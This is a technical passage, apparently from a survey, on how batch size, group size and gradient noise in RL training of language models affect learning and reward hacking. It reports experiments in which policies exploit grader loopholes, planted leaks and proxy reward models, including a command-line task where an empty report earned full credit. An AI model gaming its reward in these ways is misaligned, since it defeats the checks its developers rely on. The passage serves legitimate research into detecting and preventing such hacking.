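In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, the reward model was more accurate when the policy's optimum was flatter. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, periodically resetting the KL penalty's reference policy to the current policy. The gradient norm jumped after each reset and later fell, and the sharpness of the optimum and the reward model's loss fell with it. The resets raised the model's win rate against human-written summaries, as judged by a gold reward model, from 62.2% to 78.1%. Weaker KL penalties without resets did not match this improvement, which Ackermann and colleagues attribute to the implicit regularization in stochastic gradient descent. But gradients also shrink when a policy has little left to learn, and resets made almost no difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen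 model (82.0% compared with 82.5%).

### Explicit penalties as a test

Most of Ackermann and colleagues' evidence comes from an explicit penalty on the squared gradient. The trainer computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again from the same rollouts, and uses the difference to estimate how the penalty changes. These are the GSM8K accuracies with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge that the brackets and HTML tags fooled:

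| Policy size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The smaller policy's results are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations below 4 points. With a rule-based reward, gradient regularization raised the larger policy's accuracy only from 72.9% to 75.7%, so most of its benefit with the judge probably came from preventing the hack. Neither penalty's strength was tuned for these runs, so gradient regularization's lead over the KL penalty is less certain.

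Ackermann and colleagues used 256 rollouts per update for most tasks and 1,024 for a harder mathematics dataset, always with 8 rollouts per prompt. They never varied the batch size within a task, so their experiments don't test the effect of small batches.

One of their ablations did change the noise, by computing the second gradient from new rollouts. With a penalty of strength $\gamma$ and a perturbation of size 0.001, their code combines the two gradients as

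$$\hat g_1 + \frac{\gamma}{0.001}\,(\hat g_2 - \hat g_1)$$

If the two estimates have independent noise, the variance before clipping is about 0.6 times that of a single gradient at $\gamma = 0.0003$ and about 180 times at $\gamma = 0.01$. New rollouts gave a higher win rate than reused ones at $\gamma = 0.0003$ (53.0% against 48.7%) and a lower one at $\gamma = 0.01$ (39.3% against 47.6%). This is only weak evidence that noise does harm, because new rollouts also did 9 points worse at $\gamma = 0.001$, where the variance should be normal, and each setting had only one seed.

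Deng and colleagues got less encouraging results from gradient regularization when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a planted loophole. After one epoch the true reward was 0.39 with gradient regularization and 0.19 without it, but after two epochs it was 0.00 either way. Sharpness-aware minimization, another method for finding flat regions, failed in the same way. The loophole may have been one of the flat but wrong maxima that the theory does not rule out. If an explicit penalty only delays such a hack, the much less controlled effect of a small batch is unlikely to prevent it.

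Their own defence restricts the direction of the updates. It starts with a few supervised training steps on clean data and finds the main directions in which these steps change each layer's output. During RL, it projects every gradient onto those directions. With 1, 5 or 10 directions, the true reward was between 0.51 and 0.54 after both one and two epochs. The idea came from comparing the main update directions at steps 20 and 80, which had a similarity of about 0.8 in a clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in a hacking run.

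The projection would also remove most of the sampling noise. If noise were spread evenly over a layer with 2,048 outputs, projecting onto 10 directions would keep about 0.5% of its variance. The experiment therefore can't show whether the method works by blocking noise or by blocking a consistent push towards the loophole. The second seems more likely, because each update averaged over as many as 2,048 rollouts and the unprotected run still came close to its maximum proxy reward within about 50 steps. In small-batch runs, low similarity between checkpoints would also be a less useful warning sign, because noise rotates the update direction even without hacking.

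### Finding a rare hack and weighting it

If a hack appears with probability $q$ per rollout, the chance that the policy samples it at least once in $N$ rollouts is

$$1 - (1-q)^N$$

The batch size doesn't appear. At the rate of degenerate answers that Lyu and colleagues measured, about 1 in 9,200, a run of 100 updates with 16 rollouts each has a 16% chance of meeting one. A run of 6,400 such updates is almost certain to, and so is a run of 100 updates with 1,024 rollouts each. Small batches make discovery less likely only when a developer compares runs after equal numbers of updates. (The calculation treats $q$ as constant, although training on other answers can change it before the hack first appears.)

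Suppose one of the $G$ rollouts in a prompt's group hacks the grader and the rest fail. If GRPO's standard deviation divides by $G$, the hack's advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$, so it grows with group size. Dividing by $G-1$, as in the earlier examples, makes the advantage slightly smaller.

| | $G = 8$ | $G = 64$ |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of a lone hack | 2.65 | 7.94 |
| Its weight after averaging over the group | 0.33 | 0.12 |
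| Chance that a group contains a hack | 0.087% | 0.69% |
| Expected weight on hacks per group | 0.00029 | 0.00086 |

With the same number of prompts per update, a single hack has 2.7 times as much weight in the smaller group, so one lucky rollout can more easily dominate the update. In a batch of 8 rollouts from one prompt, the hack would determine the whole policy gradient, although Adam limits how far any parameter can move in response. But hacks appear eight times as often in the larger group, and their expected weight there is three times as high.

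Whether that leads to more hacking over a whole run again depends on the step size. For the same number of rollouts, the smaller groups allow eight times as many updates. In total, they reinforce the hack 2.7 times as much as the larger groups if the step size is unchanged, but only a third as much if it is reduced in proportion to the batch size.

Comparing the hack with an ordinary right answer avoids this dependence. On a prompt that the policy solves half the time, a right answer in an evenly split group has an advantage of 1, whatever the group size. A lone hack gets 2.65 times that weight in a group of 8 and 7.94 times in a group of 64. Larger groups therefore favour rare hacks over ordinary learning, contrary to the worry about lucky rollouts. They favour rare correct solutions to hard problems just as much, so shrinking the groups to protect against hacks also weakens learning from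 those solutions. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation, nearly removes the difference between group sizes, giving the lone hack an advantage of 0.875 with 8 rollouts and 0.984 with 64.

### When the advantage has the wrong sign

A hack can also enter through answers that are merely worse than average. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that hacking often starts when the reward model gives a bad answer a positive advantage, so that training makes it more likely. For each answer they calculate how little the last layer of the reward model would have to change to flip the advantage's sign:

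$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}$$

Here $A_j$ is the advantage, $h_j$ is the reward model's internal representation of the answer and $\bar h$ is the group's average representation. The method multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is now the size of the error to guard against. If a small error could flip the sign of an answer's advantage, that answer gets a small or negative weight.

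On the summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the method raised the win rate under the gold reward model from 21.0% to 60.0%. The policy scored 15.7% before RL. The method did not help a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the same task, and it did not prevent collapse when the KL penalty was very weak.

Small groups give some answers an advantage with the wrong sign even if the reward model is perfect, because the baseline is noisy. If rewards follow a normal distribution and the baseline is the mean of the other $G-1$ rewards, the chance of a wrong sign is $\arctan(1/\sqrt{G-1})/\pi$, which is 17% for groups of 4 and 8% for groups of 16. These errors cancel over many groups because the other answers are independent of the one being scored, whereas a reward model that overrates a certain kind of bad answer will reward it every time.

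Ono and colleagues trained with groups of 4, 8 and 16 at a constant batch size, and plain Dr. GRPO reached gold win rates of 26.2%, 21.0% and 23.2%. These differences are smaller than the standard deviation of 5.4 points across three seeds at group size 8, so there is no sign that small groups make hacking worse. The test isn't very sensitive, though, because all three runs had already lost most of what they could have gained over the starting policy.

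### How other prompts push a hack up or down

So far, we have considered only how a hack competes with other answers to the same prompt. But all prompts share the policy's weights, so an update on one prompt also changes the answers to others. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) shows that this can either suppress or amplify a hack.

Suppose a grader wrongly accepts the answer "73" on some prompts. When the policy tries "73" on one of them, it gets a positive advantage and becomes more likely. On the other prompts, "73" earns nothing, scores below the baseline and becomes less likely. In the simplest case, every prompt has the same pass rate $s$, the policy is equally likely to answer "73" everywhere, and updates carry over equally between prompts. If the grader accepts "73" on a share $u$ of the prompts, the net push is proportional to

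$$u(1-s) - (1-u)s = u - s$$

At a pass rate of 50%, training suppresses a wrong answer that the grader accepts on a quarter of the prompts and amplifies one that it accepts on all of them. The share of prompts on which a hack must work to be amplified rises with the pass rate, so a hack that grew early in training may shrink later. In a real model, whether the hack grows depends on how often the policy gives the wrong answer on prompts where the grader accepts it, relative to prompts where the grader rejects it.

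Li, Pandey and Chen tested this on 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, with the 100 two-digit strings as possible answers. The policy was a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could calculate the exact probability of every answer. On each problem, the grader accepted the right answer and one wrong answer, called the *leak*. They varied how many problems shared the same leak while keeping the grader's error rate constant. Supervised training had taught the starting policy to give the leaks occasionally, so 12.8% of its accepted answers were hacks, averaged over problems.

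Training with Adam on exact gradients, which have no sampling noise, reduced this hack fraction by 0.104 when each of the 64 problems had its own leak. When all 64 shared one leak, the fraction rose by 0.028, though the standard error was 0.050 and the final values across ten seeds ranged from 0.02 to 0.56. Training with GRPO on sampled answers, in groups of 8, reduced the fraction by 0.103 with separate leaks and raised it by 0.663 with a shared leak.

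To test whether shared weights cause the difference, they gave each problem its own copy of the network. The effect of sharing a leak disappeared, and with the universal leak the hack fraction fell by 0.090. The simple formula is only a partial account. A more detailed version correctly predicted the direction of other prompts' influence for 93% of averages over problems but only 70% of individual problems. The influences it omits were about as strong as the one it describes.

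The jump from 0.028 to 0.663 might seem to show that sampling noise greatly amplifies a widely shared hack. But the exact-gradient figure comes from a cautious choice of learning rate, the smallest one that came within 0.001 of the best proxy reward. Tripling it from 0.001 to 0.003 gave +0.600 without any sampling. The results at equal learning rates are more informative:

| Learning rate | Separate leaks, exact | Separate leaks, sampled | Shared leak, exact | Shared leak, sampled |
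|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.102 | −0.051 | −0.032 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | −0.098 | +0.028 | +0.623 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | −0.077 | +0.600 | +0.869 |

The sampled runs hacked more in every row, and by far the most for a shared leak at the middle learning rate. But this isn't a clean test of noise, because the sampled runs also divided the advantages by the group's standard deviation and the exact runs did not. When only one answer in a group of 8 fails, dividing changes its advantage from −0.875 to −2.65, so updates stay large after the policy has nearly mastered the task. A clean test would divide in both sets of runs, or in neither, and vary the group size.

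When the policy had separate parameters for each problem, sampling did not increase hacking. At a learning rate of 0.003, the hack fraction rose by 0.02 with exact gradients and fell by 0.04 with sampled GRPO. The increase in hacking in the other runs therefore seems to require weights shared across problems.

Li, Pandey and Chen also compared two repairs to the grader that removed equal numbers of errors. At a learning rate of 0.003, removing a universal leak left the policy's true accuracy 38 points higher than removing scattered leaks. At 0.001, the difference was 8 points. The kind of error and the learning rate both had large effects in these experiments, but the effect of sampling noise remains uncertain. Results from a tiny network with planted two-digit hacks also may not apply to a language model that finds its own hacks.

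### Training on a few prompts at a time

Every update in these experiments used all 64 problems, so it always combined the opposing effects of problems where the leak worked and problems where it failed. A hardware-limited batch would often contain only one kind. Suppose the grader accepts a leak on 16 of the 64 problems, the pass rate is 50%, and each update uses four problems chosen at random. In the simple model, 74% of updates make the policy less likely to use the leak, 21% have no effect on it, and 4.5% make the policy more likely to use it. The average effect is the same as with all 64 problems, so with small steps the policy should end up in much the same place after the same number of rollouts.

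Large steps could change this because the push is proportional to the leak's current probability. If a lucky series of batches makes a narrow leak more common, the policy also tries it more often on problems where it fails, and those failures lower its probability again. A leak that works everywhere has no such failures, so a chance increase leads to further increases. Few prompts per update would then mainly make runs with broadly shared hacks less predictable, and a single seed would be weak evidence of how such runs usually turn out.

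The opposing push also requires the policy to try the leak on problems that don't accept it. In the runs with separate leaks, the starting policy used a given leak about 3.3% of the time on the problem that accepted it and 0.54% of the time on each of the others. With all 64 problems in each update and groups of 8, an average update contains 0.26 successful uses of that leak and 2.7 failed ones. With four problems in each update, about 83% of updates contain no use of the leak, and those updates change its probability only through what the policy learns about other answers.

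Selecting prompts at random matters more when batches are small. If a trainer reads prompts in file order and the file groups similar tasks together, four consecutive prompts may all share the same faulty test. Each update then reinforces the hack, and nothing counteracts it until the trainer reaches a different part of the file. A batch of 64 prompts is more likely to include several kinds of task, but shuffling the file gives small batches the same average update without using more memory.

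## Experiments that change the batch size and measure task performance

In theory, a model trained with a smaller batch should learn about as much from each rollout if the developer lowers the learning rate to match. Several research groups have tested this by training the same model at different batch sizes. Nearly all used problems with checkable answers and compared the runs by accuracy.

### Batches of 512 rollouts and more

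Li, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, with GRPO on 4,853 mathematics problems. They kept the group size at 8, varied the number of prompts per update from 64 to 4,096, and scaled Adam's learning rate with the square root of the batch size. They made one update per round of sampling. They measured accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a contest for strong high-school students, averaging over 32 answers per problem.

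Runs with batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts had about the same accuracy after the same number of rollouts, to within roughly a percentage point of their average. The run with 128 prompts reached the target of 77% after 122,880 rollouts, while the runs with the two largest batches, 2,048 and 4,096 prompts, each needed 1.6 times as many. Similarly, PPO runs on a different model learned about equally well with batches of 256 to 2,048 rollouts but did worse with a batch of 4,096.

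The gradient measurements fit this pattern. If the gradient were all noise, doubling the batch from 2,048 to 4,096 prompts would multiply its typical length by 0.71, but the measured factor was 0.82. This implies a noise scale of about 3,700 prompts, not far from the earlier estimate of 5,000. With this noise scale, McCandlish and colleagues' trade-off formula predicts that batches of 2,048 and 4,096 prompts need 1.5 and 2.0 times as many rollouts as batches of 128. It also predicts that batches of 1,024 need 23% more rollouts than batches of 128. The experiment did not show this increase, but some checkpoints were about 40,000 rollouts apart, so it could easily have gone undetected.

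Retuning the learning rate mattered even for a small change in batch size. When Li, Wang and colleagues doubled the batch from 128 to 256 prompts without changing the learning rate, the run needed 67% more rollouts to reach the target, though the true figure could be as low as 50% given the gaps between checkpoints. With Adam, the simple theory predicts 41% more, because the policy moves only $1/\sqrt{2}$ as far along the gradient per rollout.

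The smallest batch in the GRPO sweep had 512 rollouts, which is 32 times the 16 used in the single-GPU runs described earlier and 64 times TRL's default on one GPU. The setup also favoured prompts with pass rates near 50%, discarded groups with identical rewards, and counted only the remaining rollouts toward the batch size. Without that filter, a batch of two prompts would often contain no gradient, which is one of the main problems of small batches. The results therefore support batch-size invariance between 512 and 8,192 rollouts, and extending it to 16 is an extrapolation.

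### Updates on 64 rollouts

Large batches did less well when Li, Quan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, also with groups of 8 and the square-root rule. They compared rounds of 512 to 8,192 rollouts and usually split each round into 8 updates, so their smallest batch had only 64 rollouts per update. At the lowest of three learning rates, training with rounds of 4,096 took 1.4 times as many rollouts to reach 15% accuracy as training with rounds of 512. It took 1.7 times as many when the learning rate was five times higher, and 2.3 times as many when it was ten times higher.

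They attribute this penalty to curvature. Under the square-root rule, a large batch covers the same distance in fewer, longer steps, and a long straight step loses more progress where the gradient changes along the way. In their model, the number of rollouts needed to reach a target is

$$N = N_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_r}{B^*}\right)$$

where $B_r$ is the number of rollouts per round and $B^*$ is a critical size that shrinks as the learning rate rises. They estimate $B^*$ at about 9,000 rollouts for the lowest learning rate and 2,000 for the highest. By this formula, making the rounds much smaller than 512 would save at most 5% of the rollouts at the lowest rate and 20% at the highest.

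The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. When Li, Quan and colleagues made only one update per round, rounds of 4,096 needed 23% or 43% more rollouts than rounds of 512, depending on the learning rate. In the 30-billion-parameter runs, the batch of 4,096 rollouts needed 20% more than the batch of 512, although Li, Wang and colleagues place both sizes in the range where batch size makes no difference.

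The small batches learned faster but were less stable at the higher learning rates. At the middle rate, one seed with 64 rollouts per update finished at 22.9% accuracy and the other collapsed to 4.8%. At the highest rate, the two seeds finished at 19.9% and 1.3%. The large batches reached higher final accuracy. These runs had no KL penalty, and the checkpoint replays showed that the PPO clip protects small batches less than large ones. Li, Quan and colleagues suggest starting with a small batch and switching to a larger one before the run fails. A developer with one GPU can increase the batch size through gradient accumulation.

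A similar trade-off between early speed and final performance appears in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which draws on more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, that work models the reward after an amount of compute $C$ as

$$r_C = r_0 + \frac{A - r_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^k}$$

Here $r_0$ is the starting reward, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute needed to reach half the total gain, and $k$ sets the steepness of the curve. Larger batches raised the ceiling but slowed early progress. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) recommends choosing settings first for their ceiling and second for their efficiency. That advice suits a developer who has enough compute to train until the curve flattens. With less compute, the run may end while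 the small batch is still ahead.

### From 4,096 rollouts down to four

Wei and colleagues tested much smaller batches, training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 mathematics problems with 4 to 4,096 rollouts per update and three seeds per setting. Every run lasted 800 updates and used Adam with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and no KL penalty. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, on five benchmarks for each run's best checkpoint, as judged on held-out problems.

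| Batch size | GRPO prompts × rollouts | Rollouts in whole run | GRPO | PPO, heavy bootstrapping | PPO, lighter bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 × 2 | 3,200 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 |
| 16 | 4 × 4 | 12,800 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 |
| 64 | 8 × 8 | 51,200 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 |
| 256 | 16 × 16 | 204,800 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 |
| 1,024 | 64 × 16 | 819,200 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 |
| 4,096 | 256 × 16 | 3,276,800 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 |

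*Bootstrapping* means estimating an advantage partly from the critic's predictions for later points in the answer instead of only from the final reward. PPO used one rollout per prompt throughout.

The starting model scored 20.0%, so even updates on four rollouts doubled its accuracy. Increasing the batch size from 4 to 4,096 rollouts with GRPO added another 8 points and used 1,024 times as much data. The runs had the same number of updates, which makes small batches look worse than they would if the runs had used the same number of rollouts. The whole run at batch size 4 used fewer rollouts than the first update at batch size 4,096. The run at batch size 64 reached 44.9% with as many rollouts as the largest-batch run used in its first 12 or 13 updates, when the larger run's learning rate was still warming up.

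The fixed learning rate complicates the comparison. Under the square-root rule, the rate should be 32 times lower at batch size 4 than at 4,096, so it was probably far from the best setting for at least one end of the table. The policies also probably drifted by very different amounts. According to the earlier formula for Adam, the same number of updates at the same learning rate produces about the same KL from noise at every batch size, but much more KL from the true gradient when the batch is large. The extra 8 points may therefore come from the policy moving further as well as more accurately.

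Chen, Min and colleagues made a similar comparison with a 7-billion-parameter model in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025). Training with 1,024 prompts per update gave faster early gains and smaller fluctuations than training with 128. Each larger update used eight times as many rollouts, which alone could explain the faster start.

### Why a critic helps more with small batches

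In the table, both versions of PPO beat GRPO at the smallest batch sizes, but the lead disappears as the batch grows. Wei and colleagues attribute this to how closely the estimated gradient's direction matches the true gradient's. They consider only direction because Adam largely cancels changes in the gradient's magnitude.

Suppose an estimator's average gradient makes an angle with the true gradient whose cosine is $c$, and let $\nu$ be the estimator's noise scale. For a batch of $B$ rollouts, the average component along the true gradient is $c$ times the length of the mean gradient, whatever the batch size. Noise makes the batch gradient longer by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+\nu/B}$. Dividing the first by the second gives the expected cosine between the batch gradient and the true gradient:

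$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(\hat g_B, g)] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

With $c = 1$ and a noise scale of 1,000 rollouts, the cosine is 0.18 for a batch of 32 and 0.58 for a batch of 512. Squaring these gives 3% and 34%, which are the same fractions of the best possible progress as in the earlier example from McCandlish and colleagues. A larger batch brings the cosine closer to $c$ but can't raise it above that.

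The bias that a bootstrapping critic can add shows up as a lower $c$. Suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and a noise scale of 400, while GRPO has $c = 1$ and a noise scale of 1,000. At a batch size of 32, PPO's cosine is 0.22 and GRPO's is 0.18. The two are equal at

$$B^* = \frac{c_{\mathrm{PPO}}^2\,\nu_{\mathrm{GRPO}} - c_{\mathrm{GRPO}}^2\,\nu_{\mathrm{PPO}}}{c_{\mathrm{GRPO}}^2 - c_{\mathrm{PPO}}^2} \approx 667$$

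rollouts, and GRPO leads above that.

Wei and colleagues checked the cosine formula on two simulated control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million trajectories. The median error was 0.003 in one task and 0.015 in the other. They did not run this check on language models, where Adam and slightly outdated rollouts weaken the link between the cosine and progress.

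The training results follow the predicted pattern. In mathematics, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 2.7 points at batch size 4 and 1.9 points at 16. GRPO outperformed the heavily bootstrapped version of PPO starting at 1,024 rollouts. It matched two versions with less bootstrapping, one starting at 256 rollouts and the other at 1,024.

GRPO needed larger batches to overtake heavily bootstrapped PPO on longer tasks. On a simulated pendulum, it overtook PPO at a batch size of 4 when episodes lasted 5 actions, 256 when they lasted 25, and 65,536 when they lasted 200. Wei and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to carry out command-line tasks of up to 64 turns. PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512 rollouts, and the methods tied at 2,048. Each of these settings had only one training seed.

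The critic also saved computation in the small-batch command-line runs. PPO with 128 rollouts per update scored 33.8%, slightly above GRPO's 32.9% with 512 rollouts, and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The 91 hours exclude about 50 hours of critic pretraining, which all the PPO runs shared. A developer who trains only once would have to add those hours, but PPO would still use less computation than GRPO. At 2,048 rollouts, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computation.

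A developer may not have enough memory to use this advantage, since a fully trained critic can take up as much memory as the policy. A critic therefore suits developers who have room for a second model but limited compute for rollouts. Developers whose GPU barely holds the policy will usually have to collect more rollouts instead.

### Dividing a fixed number of rollouts

An update with 256 rollouts can use 256 prompts once each, one prompt 256 times, or anything in between. In *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried every split in powers of two on a single GPU with 40 GB of memory. They used three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and two sets of math problems. The table shows the share of test problems each model solved on its first attempt.

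| Model | GSM8K, 256 prompts × 1 | GSM8K, 32 prompts × 8 | MATH, 256 prompts × 1 | MATH, 32 prompts × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Using 32 prompts with 8 rollouts each was the best split, or close to it, for every model and dataset. This agrees with the rough variance rule given earlier, which favoured groups of 4 to 11 in its two examples. The benefit ranged from 16 points for Qwen on GSM8K to one point for OLMo on MATH, where OLMo barely improved under any setting.

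The split probably doesn't fully explain the larger gains. A run with one rollout per prompt either has no group baseline or needs extra rollouts to compute one. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues generated extra rollouts, sampling eight answers per prompt and training on one. Also, Qwen scored 0.40 on GSM8K with 256 prompts, below the 0.45 it reached with 32 prompts, one rollout each and the raw reward as the advantage. Less gradient noise should not make a policy worse, so something else, such as the number of updates, may have differed between those runs.

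With 32 prompts per update, going from 1 to 64 rollouts per prompt raised test scores by 4 to 17 points. With 8 rollouts per prompt, going from 32 to 128 prompts changed test scores by −2 to +5 points, while accuracy on the training problems rose by 5 to 13 points. For Llama on GSM8K, training accuracy rose from 0.87 to 0.95 while test accuracy fell from 0.64 to 0.62. This looks like overfitting, since the policy improved only on the problems it was trained on.

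Xie and colleagues also tried to get the baseline of a large group while generating fewer new rollouts. They stored recent rollouts for each prompt and used them only to compute advantages, while the gradient came from new rollouts. One new rollout and seven stored ones per prompt gave learning curves that overlapped with those for eight new rollouts. If this result holds up, developers could generate one-eighth as many rollouts. But when the seven extra rollouts were new and still used only to compute advantages, Qwen reached only 0.48 on GSM8K, compared with 0.56 when it trained on all eight. Older rollouts should not give a better baseline than new ones, so the result with stored rollouts needs an independent test.

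For larger models and batches, group size seems less important. Li, Wang and colleagues compared groups of 8 and 16 at 1,024 and 2,048 rollouts per update and found nearly identical learning curves at each total. This fits Bansal and colleagues' finding that noise within prompts dominates. In Wei and colleagues' mathematics measurements at a batch size of 4,096, the gradient cosine for groups of 16 was within 0.015 of the cosine for the best group size. Neither result covers batches of 16 or 32 rollouts, where groups of 16 leave room for only one or two prompts.

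The best group size also depends on whether computation or distinct problems are scarce. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* found that the best size for a fixed amount of computation changed with the amount available. For a fixed number of distinct problems, groups of 32 gave the lowest test error, but they used eight times as many rollouts as groups of 4, the smallest size tested. It also found no significant harm from repeating a smaller set of problems up to 25 times, though 100 repetitions led to overfitting. A developer with a few thousand good problems is therefore more likely to run short of computation than of problems, which is a reason to avoid very large groups.

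### Splitting one round of sampling into many updates

Some experiments described as batch-size comparisons mainly vary how many updates the trainer makes before it samples again. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, first trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with 512 prompts per round, split into 16 updates of 32 prompts. The answers grew shorter and the validation scores fell. When they switched to 64 prompts per round with a single update, the answers grew longer and the scores remained stable.

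The number of prompts per update only doubled, from 32 to 64, while the number of updates per round fell from 16 to one. Outdated rollouts are therefore a more likely cause of the instability than gradient noise. Nohara and colleagues also found that the gap between the token probabilities computed by the inference engine and those computed by the training engine widened substantially in the run with 16 updates per round. Numerical precision also contributed to instability. A different 1.5-billion-parameter model diverged in both runs with the usual 16-bit format but trained stably with a more precise one.

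*RLEP* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 512 prompts per round, split into either 16 updates of 32 prompts or 8 updates of 64. The model learned faster at first with the smaller minibatches but reached higher final accuracy with the larger ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that minibatch size matters because it changes how much of the data the clip affects. Step size is another possible explanation. If both runs used the same learning rate, then under the simple theory for Adam the smaller minibatches moved the policy about 1.4 times as far per rollout, which could explain both the faster start and the earlier decline.

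Chen and colleagues also got better test scores when every update used rollouts from the current policy than when some rollouts came from an older policy.

A developer who samples 32 rollouts, makes one update and samples again has a small batch but no outdated data. The failures with 16 updates per round are weak evidence about that setup. The collapses in Li, Quan and colleagues' small-batch runs are not conclusive either, because those runs made 8 updates per round. To test the effect of batch size alone, an experiment would need to use very small batches of new rollouts and retune the learning rate for each batch size.

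### Accuracy when a checker supplies the reward

In the mathematics experiments, a rule rewarded the policy if its final answer matched the known one. The researchers then measured accuracy on new problems in much the same way. If the policy had learned a trick that fooled both the training and test checkers, the result would have looked like an improvement in mathematical ability.

Programmatic checks on more open-ended tasks can have larger gaps. Wei and colleagues excluded one command-line task from their evaluation because missing input data let an empty report receive full credit. They found that fault in a benchmark of 100 tasks, and their training set had 14,101 tasks. Any similar faults in the training set would have rewarded the policy at every batch size, and the final scores would not show at which batch sizes the policy exploited them most.

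The point at which runs are compared can also hide overoptimization. Wei and colleagues represent each run in their mathematics experiments by its best checkpoint. If accuracy peaked at 48% in two runs, then fell to 30% in one and stayed level in the other, the table would list both at 48%. Li, Wang and colleagues count rollouts only until a run reaches 77%, so their count also leaves out any later decline. The complete learning curves are more informative, but with an accurate checker, a decline would be more likely to reflect instability than exploitation of the reward.

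Policies with equal accuracy can also differ in KL drift from the starting policy. Changes in wording, length and other habits don't affect an accurate checker's scores, but they may make a reward model trained on the starting policy's answers less accurate.

These batch sizes may not apply to learned rewards. Groups with no gradient are common when a checker scores answers 0 or 1, but a reward model nearly always gives different answers at least slightly different scores, so almost every group produces a gradient.

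## Experiments that measure overoptimization against a gold reward

To observe overoptimization, experimenters have to track both the proxy reward and a gold reward during a run. Human ratings would be the natural gold reward, but most researchers can't afford enough of them to plot it over a whole run. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model instead of human raters, and several later studies have followed this design.

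### A large reward model in place of human raters

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same prompt. The label always favoured the answer with the higher gold score. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. They also scored the policy's answers with the gold model during training, but those scores were not used to train the policy. They normalised the gold scores so that the starting policy averages zero and one unit is one standard deviation.

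They optimized the proxy in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the weights alone, draws $n$ answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The KL divergence from the starting policy is then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 5.9 nats (natural-log units) for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 for $n = 60{,}000$. The $n$ here is not a batch size. A larger $n$ always selects harder on the proxy, while a larger RL batch only makes the gradient estimate more accurate.

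### Where the gold reward peaks

Gao and colleagues plot the gold reward $R$ against $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, because KL grows with the square of a small change in the policy and its root therefore behaves like a distance. Two formulas fitted their curves:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and on the method, and this $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first and $\beta$ how strongly overoptimization pulls it back down. For RL, setting the derivative to zero gives

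$$\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$ (illustrative values, not fitted ones). The gold reward peaks at 1.48, where $d^* = e^2 \approx 7.4$, a KL of about 55 nats. The position of the peak is very sensitive to $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ by a tenth, to 0.18, moves the peak to 106 nats and raises the gold reward there to 1.86. In the RL experiments, $\alpha$ stayed nearly the same for proxies of every size and $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so policies could be optimized much further against larger reward models before the gold reward declined.

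The RL curve always has the same shape when distance and gold reward are measured relative to their values at the peak. At $c$ times the peak distance, the gold reward is $c(1 - \log c)$ times its maximum. This is 85% at half the peak distance, 61% at twice the distance and zero at $e$ times the distance, so stopping too early loses less gold reward than stopping too late by the same factor.

Gao and colleagues tested the best-of-$n$ formula more strictly than the RL formula. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed it up to 60,000. They chose the RL formula after seeing all the data, and tested only whether constants fitted at low KL predicted the rest of the curve. The RL formula also can't hold close to the starting policy, because its slope is infinite there. An alternative with $\log(1+d)$ avoids that problem but extrapolated worse.

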